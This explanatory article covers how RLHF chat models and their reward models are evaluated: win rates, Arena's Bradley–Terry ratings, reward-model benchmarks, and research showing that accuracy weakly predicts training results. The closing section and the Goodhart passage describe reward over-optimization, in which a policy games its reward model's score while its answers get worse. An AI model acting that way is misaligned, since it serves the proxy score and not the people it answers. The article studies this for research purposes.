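# Evaluating language models trained with human feedback: reward-model accuracy, win rates, style and benchmark contamination

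## What is measured when a chat model trained on human feedback is evaluated?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers use it after the model has learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of general text. It is part of post-training, which covers all training after that first phase. RLHF did much to turn text predictors into chatbots like ChatGPT, which was released to the public in late 2022.

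Developers can't directly measure how good a chat model's conversations are, so they use proxies to judge whether training worked: how often a model of human preferences agrees with real human choices, how people vote when they see two answers side by side, how another language model grades the answers, and how many questions the model gets right on a fixed test. Each proxy measures something real, but it may not track quality closely.

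### The three steps of RLHF

After only its first phase of training, a language model mostly continues documents. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives Llama 3.1 405B at this stage the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments of web text about Jeb Bush, online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had full post-training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

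The recipe behind that change comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in three steps. A single prompt from Lambert's book can illustrate all three: "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking."

First, people write good answers to prompts of this kind, and the developers fine-tune the model to imitate those answers. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for its labeling work, and this stage used about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model replies to the user instead of continuing the user's text.

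In the second step, a labeler ranks several replies that the model produced to one prompt. For example, one reply to the panicking presenter might bluntly tell the user to practice the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. Another might acknowledge the stress, suggest a single practice run and one or two points for the audience to remember, and then tell the user to rest. A labeler who picks the second reply produces a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt plus a label for the preferred one. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number for an answer. Training pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one.

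Developers collect choices between answers because, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A preference pair shows that one answer was judged better than the other, but both may be wrong. The strength of the preference is usually lost. Anthropic's early labelers marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training the reward model.

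The third step is reinforcement learning. The model, now called the "policy", writes answers to more prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels). The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most implementations subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy's answers drift from those of the model it started from. Without a restraint like this, the policy can learn to produce nonsense that scores well. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the latest policy's answers and repeat the process.

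Human judgment therefore shapes the finished model indirectly, through a reward model that generalizes from a limited number of choices. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these choices were mostly those of their own labelers and researchers. In a small test, labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate. This is mildly reassuring, but it is little evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

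### Why chat has no answer key

The presentation example has no single correct reply, since some users would want the blunt reply rather than the warm one. Lambert illustrates the problem by contrasting two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from ChatGPT, with the question of who is president of the United States, which anyone can check. Much of what people ask chatbots for is like the poems in having no single correct answer. Among the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected for their reward model, 45.6% asked for generated text such as stories, 11.2% for brainstorming and 8.4% for chat. The categories that come closest to having correct answers (classification, extraction, and questions about a supplied text) made up 8% in total.

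Reward-model accuracy, one of the four stand-ins, is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the person chose. Developers compute it on pairs they kept out of training, and guessing would give 50%. It doesn't directly measure the chat model, but developers care about it because the chat model's training depends on the reward model's scores.

Human votes measure the chat model itself. OpenAI's labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% (±3 points) of comparisons. This share is called a win rate, and it depends on the opponent and the prompts. When the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%.

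The best-known public source of votes is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, votes for one (or for "tie" or "both are bad"), and then learns the models' names. The site collects comparisons because nobody could hold so many strangers to one consistent grading scale. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

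A cheaper option is to replace the voter with an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers or picks the better of two. Early tests such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval used GPT-4 as the judge.

Benchmarks, the remaining stand-in, are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually with an answer key or an automatic check. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K has grade-school math problems. Chiang and colleagues grant that such tests are inexpensive and reproducible, but object that the questions are closed-ended, unlike most real use, and that a fixed set can leak into training data.

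A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Human raters preferred InstructGPT's answers, but RLHF lowered its scores on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues had to mix some of the original text-prediction training back in to reduce the decline. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of public benchmark tasks, FLAN and T0. Those models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons, respectively, against a baseline that InstructGPT beat 73.4% of the time. The amount of benchmark-like training was therefore a poor guide to which of the three models best suited OpenAI's customers.

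### The Bradley–Terry formula

Votes and preference pairs are both records of wins and losses. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such records into ratings by giving each competitor a single positive number for its strength. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), a review of the statistics, writes the probability that competitor *i* beats competitor *j* as

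$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

where π is strength. A competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four.

Arena reports strength on a logarithmic scale borrowed from chess. With ratings R, the same formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. The probability is then 1/(1 + 0.56), or about 64%. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, rated GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and Claude 2.1 at 1118, so the formula predicts that voters would choose GPT-4-Turbo about 64% of the time.

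| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 300 | 85% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only the differences between models' ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every model on the list would change no prediction. A rating of 1217 on its own does not measure how good a model is.

The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, it predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. This is convenient for a leaderboard with dozens of models, but it assumes that one number per model is enough to predict every result. The prediction for A against C may be poor if voters prefer A to B for its code and B to C for its prose.

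LMSYS originally used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, whose skill changes, but a released language model mostly stays the same, and the site has the full history of votes. In December 2023, LMSYS therefore switched to the Bradley–Terry method, which fits all the ratings together by finding the set that makes the recorded votes most probable, whatever their order. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Arena's *FAQ* still describes this method in 2026, and *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking package, implements it for all of the site's leaderboards.

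Reward models use the same formula during training. The competitors are now two answers to one prompt, the ratings are reward scores *r*, and the base of the exponent is *e*:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

If the warm reply to the nervous presenter scores 1.2 and the blunt one 0.4, the difference of 0.8 gives the warm reply a 69% chance of being chosen. The training loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeler's actual choice. It is 0.37 if the labeler chose the warm reply and 1.17 if the labeler chose the blunt one, so a less expected label changes the reward model more. A gap of 100 Arena points equals a reward difference of about 0.58.

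Training the reward model and ranking the finished chatbot thus use the same algebra. Both reduce preference to one number, so a leaderboard of this type is poorly suited to detecting what that reduction lost in training.

### Reliability, validity and Goodhart's law

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A grader that always picks the answer with more words will choose the warm reply to the presentation prompt on every run. It is perfectly reliable but has almost no validity as a measure of helpfulness.

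Some benchmark questions have disputable official answers. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, cites a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written problems. The official answer is oganesson, but chemists expect oganesson to be solid and reactive, and it has existed only as about five atoms made in laboratories. On every run, a model earns the point for giving the official answer and loses it for rejecting that answer on good grounds.

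Human judgments often have the opposite problem. A nervous presenter's choice between two replies is a fairly valid test of what developers want to know, but another presenter may choose differently. Collecting more votes helps average out these differences, but repeating the word count does not make it a better test.

A measure can also become less valid as it is used. Goodhart's law, in its popular wording, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." RLHF is exposed to this problem by design because its third step makes the reward score the target. A company also turns leaderboard ratings or benchmark scores into targets when it uses them to choose which version to release, though this happens more slowly and through the decisions of its staff.

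### How evaluation practice has changed

Lambert divides the history of post-training evaluation into periods that reflect what developers were training for at the time. In 2022 and 2023 they wanted a pleasant and capable chatbot, and they typically tested models with MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. Developers then found that post-training could improve much more than chat. In 2024, Tülu 3 tested knowledge, reasoning, math, code, instruction following and safety, with at least one separate benchmark for each.

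Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, soon scored near the maximum on many of those tests. Developers moved to harder material: graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, recent AIME math contests, and software repairs in SWE-bench. Evaluations now focus on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Experienced professionals write many of the tests, and the experts behind GDPVal's tasks average 14 years in their industries.

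Agent tests also changed what a score describes, because the model now runs inside a harness (the prompts, tools and code that take it through a task), which can greatly affect the score. Lambert cites one environment from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-built one.

Preference measures are still used alongside checkable tasks because a passing test shows that code works, but not whether the explanation beside it is clear or the tone suits the user. When Anthropic and OpenAI released Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in the same week of February 2026, the differences on headline benchmarks were tiny, and by Lambert's account people told the two models apart by using them. Companies also make small changes to a model's personality, and Lambert notes in the textbook that standard benchmarks often miss them. To evaluate qualities like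 these, companies still run A/B tests, in which users see answers from two versions, and compute ratings from the users' choices. Some also put unreleased models on Arena under codenames, and Arena tells visitors that their votes can influence which of those models go forward.

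## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better chat model?

Developers want to know whether a reward model is good before they train a chat model with it and users vote on the result. The direct test is to train a chat model with each candidate reward model and compare the results, but this is slow and expensive, so most developers measure the reward model's accuracy on preference pairs instead.

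Accuracy helps rule out bad reward models, but it is a weak guide to which of several decent ones will train the best chat model. Researchers have found cases in which the more accurate reward model produced the worse chat model. Accuracy is a much better guide when the reward model is used only to choose among finished answers.

### How reward-model benchmarks work

Lambert and other researchers released RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a good answer and a worse one, and a reward model earns a point by scoring the good one higher. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training reward models, counts 447 math pairs, 984 code pairs and 740 safety pairs. The other 800 or so cover chat, and more than half of those are deliberately tricky. Each code pair contains a working program and a buggy one. Safety pairs test whether the reward model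 scores a refusal higher when one is called for, and an answer higher when it isn't.

A reward model could do well on such pairs for a bad reason, for instance by favoring long or well-formatted answers that happen to be correct. RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, tests for this. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), it targets two weaknesses that RewardBench rarely exposes, which are missing small differences in content and favoring an answer for its style. Each prompt has a correct answer and one with a subtle error, both written in three styles from terse to elaborately formatted, which makes nine comparisons. The wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the hard comparisons, the right answer does in the easy ones, and the styles match in the normal ones.

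In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) object to testing reward models on planted errors. During training, a reward model has to score the mistakes that a language model makes on its own, which may look quite different. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes that 6,120 people cast on Arena, comparing answers from 20 leading models. The second uses 2,555 prompts from five tests with automatic checks, including the math test MATH and the coding test MBPP-Plus. Each of these prompts comes with 32 answers from a single language model, some right and some wrong, and the reward model has to tell them apart. The most accurate dedicated reward model in the original results, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6% of the human votes. That is better than it sounds, because voters often disagree with one another.

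*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. The researchers took about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and checked every prompt for overlap with twenty common tests. The reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. This is harder than choosing between two, because a reward model that ranks the correct answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, will rank it above all three only 73% of the time.

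The overall score is the plain average of the scores in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. Prompts in the ties domain, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several equally good answers. A reward model does well on these prompts if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers.

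Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original RewardBench. The best reached 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Malik and colleagues found that the old and new scores agreed less well for other developers' reward models than for their own, which suggests that some developers had been tuning to the original benchmark.

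### What accuracy leaves out

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define the accuracy of a reward model *r* on a prompt *x* as

$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathrm{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y')) = \mathrm{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\,\big]\Big]$$

Here *y* and *y′* are two answers drawn from a collection of pairs *D*, and *r_G* is the true reward, an assumed score that captures what people want. The bracket equals 1 when the reward model and the true reward put the two answers in the same order, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average value of the bracket over pairs. Nobody has access to the true reward, so evaluations use a human label or an answer key instead.

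Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, so the size of the gap has no effect. For the two replies to the nervous presenter in the previous section, suppose one reward model gives the warm reply 1.2 and the blunt reply 0.4, while another gives them 0.41 and 0.40. If the user prefers the warm reply, both models count as correct.

The result also depends on *D*. Benchmark pairs are usually off-policy, meaning that other models wrote the answers. In RLHF, the reward model scores on-policy answers, which come from the model being trained. A reward model may be good at telling a GPT-4 answer from a much weaker model's answer but bad at ranking sixteen similar answers from one small model.

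### The 2024 evidence

By the end of 2024, several groups had noticed that more accurate reward models didn't reliably produce better chat models. Razin and colleagues cite three papers that report this, by Ivison, Chen, Wen and their respective colleagues. According to Malik and colleagues, Ivison's group found that reward models with quite different benchmark accuracies produced about equally good chat models.

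Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test, because real people judged the outcome. They picked nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. The top-scoring answer was labeled "chosen" and an answer from a random place in the ranking "rejected". They then trained nine copies of Llama, one for each reward model, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from these pairs without needing a reward model to score new answers during training. Over six days in September 2024, Arena visitors cast 12,190 votes on the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models.

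The nine copies received ratings from 1172 to 1216, a spread that implies a 56% win rate for the best over the worst. The original Llama model was rated 1178. Four of the copies scored slightly lower than that, though within the margin of error. One of those four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine reward models.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings. Accuracy on PPE's Arena votes predicted them much better, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark (1 would be a perfect match). That figure is somewhat suspect because it rests on only nine reward models and the researchers compared many metrics to see which predicted best. The votes in PPE also came from the same website as the votes on the finished models. Still, accuracy was informative when measured on pairs that resembled the final test, but not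 when measured on RewardBench's pairs among reward models already near the top of RewardBench.

### Why small score gaps slow training

Razin and colleagues supplied a mechanism. In the third step of RLHF, the algorithm makes each answer more or less likely depending on how far its score is above or below the policy's average. In the simplest setting, where each possible answer has its own adjustable number, training changes that number in proportion to the answer's current probability times the answer's score minus the average.

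If the policy writes the warm and blunt replies equally often, the reward model that gives them 1.2 and 0.4 has an average reward of 0.8, and the upward push on the warm reply is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Under the reward model that gives 0.41 and 0.40, the push is 0.5 × 0.005, or 0.0025, which is eighty times weaker even though both reward models rank the replies correctly. With the second reward model, the average reward changes so little as the policy's settings change that an algorithm that follows the slope hardly moves.

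Reward variance measures how flat the ground is. For a policy π and a prompt *x*, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

or half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers that the policy might give. It is 0.16 for the first reward model in the example and 0.000025 for the second. Because the answers come from the policy, reward variance is a property of the reward model and the policy together.

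Multiplying all the scores by a large number raises the variance, but real training estimates the slope from a small sample of answers, and multiplication enlarges the noise in that estimate along with the signal. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, rescaling didn't change the overall pattern. They put all reward models on a common scale before comparing variances, so that a difference reflects how well a reward model separates answers rather than the units it uses.

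They proved three theorems about this.

The first puts a floor under training time. Let *t* be the time that training needs to raise the average reward by some fixed amount. Then

$$t \;\geq\; C \cdot \big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where *C* depends on the size of the desired gain, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the maximum answer length and the network itself. Cutting the variance by a factor of eight doubles the floor, and cutting it by a factor of a thousand multiplies it by ten. The floor applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. The proof shows that when variance is low, the slope is close to zero and so are the higher derivatives that would let it steepen quickly, so the policy can't soon wander off the flat ground. The theorem doesn't predict how long training will actually take, and high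 variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

The second theorem is that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward rises as slowly as you like, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises quickly. The perfect reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one scores a single excellent answer far above the rest, which it ranks in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy could be as low as 0.2%, but training still pushes the policy toward the excellent answer. The speed depends on how often the policy writes that answer to begin with.

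This is an existence proof, and real reward models don't look like either extreme. Razin and colleagues say that accurate reward models are not inherently bad for training. A more general version of their theorem shows that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well and others badly.

The third theorem shows that no ranking of reward models holds for every policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score to an excellent answer A and the same low score to all other answers, and a second reward model does the same for a different excellent answer, B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never B will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The order reverses for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never A. This happens even if both policies start with the same average true reward.

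All three theorems assume exact gradients and vanishingly small training steps. The second and third also assume that the policy is a table with a separate entry for every possible answer, unlike a real language model. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the effect matters in practice.

### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with six reward models built to differ in accuracy and variance. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward and labeled all the preference pairs. They trained five of the six on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, written by Pythia, and off-policy pairs from the public UltraFeedback dataset. They made the sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. They also trained a policy on the true reward itself.

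| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

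The perfectly accurate reward model with squeezed scores produced a smaller gain in true reward than models whose on-policy accuracy was only 59% to 66%. After one pass through the training prompts, that gain correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with off-policy accuracy and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. The best predictor was an average of variance and accuracy, at 0.94. During the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as the gains from the imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse.

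The negative correlations for accuracy are easy to overinterpret because they come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. They note that the relationship can differ with another set of models. The other five were trained in the ordinary way, and the table shows that ranking them by on-policy accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by variance. The experiment therefore can't separate their effects for ordinary reward models. It does show that off-policy accuracy, which most benchmarks report, can be misleading. Of the five, the reward model with the best off-policy accuracy had the worst on-policy accuracy and the lowest variance.

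Another limitation is that the true reward is simulated. Researchers can measure it as often as they want, but it comes from ArmoRM, a reward model with faults of its own, and people might have rated the trained policies differently. The results held with a smaller Pythia model and with a different reward model used as the true reward.

In a second experiment, the researchers used four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9 to train several Pythia and Llama models. As the third theorem predicts, the best reward model varied from one policy to the next, and the most accurate was not always the most effective. The experiment also shows why variance alone is a bad criterion. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score but the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it made the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but not in the true reward, because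 much of what it rewarded was wrong.

Razin and colleagues give two reasons to value accuracy. First, a more accurate reward model is usually harder to exploit, so the policy is less likely to find bad answers that score well. Second, accuracy matters more for some uses of the reward model than for others. In best-of-*n* sampling, the chat model writes *n* answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This involves no training, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. Scores of 0.41 and 0.40 select the warm reply, just as 1.2 and 0.4 do. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal for this method.

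### Best-of-n, RLHF and lineage

Malik and colleagues tested both uses of a reward model, and their results fit this distinction well. For best-of-*n*, they used Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model fine-tuned on example answers but not yet trained on preferences. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of math, code, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average test score of the answers it picked. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among only the top ten. The result is still strong evidence that the benchmark measures something useful.

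The relationship was less clear with RLHF. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged the results over nine tests. The model averaged 54.1 before this training, and a comparable model trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averages 60.3. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores produced smaller gains, but all those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the model to about the level of the DPO model. A difference of almost 19 points on the benchmark therefore had little visible effect on the result.

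Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this, and all of these had started from a different model than the policy did. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct produced poor results when used to train a Tülu policy, although both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their post-training. Performance also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different prompts than the ones used in PPO. The gap remained when the mismatched reward models were rerun with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. Other benchmarks also predicted RLHF results poorly, so the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2.

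A plausible explanation is that a reward model is most reliable on answers like those that the models it was built from would write. Malik and colleagues treat lineage as a matter of on-policy versus off-policy data, which is consistent with the third theorem of Razin and colleagues. They didn't measure whether low variance caused the drop, and they tested only one policy. Because mixing tokenizers (the components that split text into units) is awkward, all 17 reward models also shared one with the Tülu model, so the experiment didn't test more distantly related reward models.

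They recommend copying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe, using one's own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Tests from late 2025 and 2026

Several later papers test this with newer models, and most find that accuracy only weakly predicts RLHF results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used 13 reward models to train four small models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The paper shares several authors with the 2025 paper and also simulates the true reward, so it isn't an independent replication, but it doesn't rely on a reward model built to make the point.

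Shang and colleagues attribute this partly to accuracy counting all mistakes equally. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes does little harm. Misjudging a bad answer also does little harm if its score still falls below the policy's average, because training will make the answer rarer anyway. Some mistakes even help. Suppose the best answer deserves 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy writes the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. With these correct scores, training first pushes the policy toward the mediocre answer, where it can get stuck for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training pushes the policy straight toward the best one.

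The researchers therefore devised a version of accuracy that doesn't count a misranking as an error when all of the worse answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations with those results were also below 0.4, so it doesn't seem to be enough for picking a good reward model.

A different problem affects generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment before naming the better answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, and used each to train Qwen3-8B. Their accuracies were within a point of each other on three benchmarks (87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, for example). In both runs, the policy's score from its reward model rose steadily, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained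 with RRM-32B collapsed.

Lai and colleagues think the reason is in the written judgments. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but gives its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points rather than sympathy. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match a reference judgment, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across the reward models they tested, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policy at only 0.22 to 0.38, while a score that also required sound reasons correlated at 0.92 or more. The higher correlation is probably inflated. It comes from a handful of reward models, including some that the researchers had trained to do well on their own metric, and the one collapsed run could account for much of it.

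In a large training project, Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a chat test. The reward model's size predicted results better. The smallest reward model, with 7 billion parameters, tended to make the policy's answers longer, while the one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable and gave the best results.

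In creative writing, the more accurate reward models usually produced worse chat models. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of five sizes to choose the better of two stories. Some judges only named the winner, and others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the answer-only judge produced a model that wrote better stories. In one comparison, the model trained with the answer-only judge peaked at a rating of 961, while the model trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501.

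This result calls for caution because the two kinds of judge differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned. The ratings also came from a larger reference judge trained on Reddit votes. That judge was an answer-only model, so it may have rated policies trained with answer-only judges too highly. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) found more evidence that accuracy matters. It studied graders that check medical, legal and financial answers against a list of criteria, which differs somewhat from predicting preferences. It measured how well each grader agreed with three leading language models, rather than with human labels. Agreement helped predict how well a grader would train a policy, particularly when agreement was low. In one comparison, training with the grader that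 had the lowest agreement left a small policy well below its starting score. But agreement didn't identify the best grader. On one set of medical questions, GPT oss 20B agreed with the leading models more than Grok 4.20 did, yet the policy it trained scored 0.37, against 0.46 for the one trained with Grok.

Newer benchmarks target particular uses. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists one for long documents and one for the tastes of individual users. Reward models' rankings on the latter, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), have a correlation of 0.26 with their best-of-*n* results and 0.37 with their PPO results. These correlations are weak, but those for the two older personalized test sets in the same comparison were at most 0.14. In *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of counseling conversations, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.63 with best-of-*n*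 results, measured by similarity to real counselors' replies. So the correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found doesn't fully carry over to specialized tasks, even for best-of-*n*, the use that accuracy predicts best.

### How to read an accuracy score

Suppose a developer is choosing between two reward models that score 76% and 73% on RewardBench 2. Both scores are far above the 25% expected from guessing, so both models can distinguish good answers from bad ones on general material. For best-of-*n* sampling on ordinary questions, the 76% model is the reasonable choice, though the expected benefit is small.

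For RLHF, a three-point difference in accuracy is almost no reason to prefer one reward model over another. It matters more whether one of them was built from the same model as the policy and trained on similar prompts. If a reward model scored only 35%, the developer could reject it without training a policy, because very weak reward models tend to give poor results.

The developer can also have the policy answer a few hundred of its own training prompts, which Shang and colleagues point out costs little compared with a full training run. Scoring those answers with each reward model shows how widely the scores spread, and labeling some pairs gives the on-policy accuracy. Each reward model's weakest category is also worth checking. When Frick and colleagues compared ways of combining category scores, the low scores predicted the final Arena ratings better than the average did, perhaps because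 a policy can exploit any weak spot during training. None of these checks has a good enough record to replace a trial run, so a developer who can afford to train a small policy with each reward model should still do that.

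## When does a higher reward score stop meaning a better answer?

A reward model that ranks existing chatbots' answers well can still be a bad target for training, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, including answers unlike any the reward model learned from. Suppose that, in the preference data, raters usually prefer warm replies over blunt ones when someone is nervous about a presentation. Warmth is then a fair guide to quality among ordinary replies, but a policy trained to maximize the reward model's score may write four paragraphs of reassurance and no advice about the presentation.

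Researchers call this reward over-optimization. The score keeps climbing after the answers have stopped improving, and sometimes while they get worse.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Tracking answer quality throughout training would have required far too many human labels, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model and treated its scores as the true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used most of those labels to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model.

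Gold reward rose at first and later fell, while proxy reward kept rising. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy picked the best of ten answers, it chose "A sponge". From 100 answers, it chose a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 versus 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 versus 0.48).

Results for single prompts are noisy, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. Out of 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy picked one about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. People might have scored the answers differently from the gold model, as with the simulated true reward in the previous section.

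### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They measured this with KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If the trained policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write each answer it now gives, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For best-of-*n*, the divergence can be calculated without measurement, as approximately log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

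With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold reward fits

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here α reflects how fast the gold reward rises early on, and β reflects how quickly further optimization reduces the gain. Both depend on the reward model and the method.

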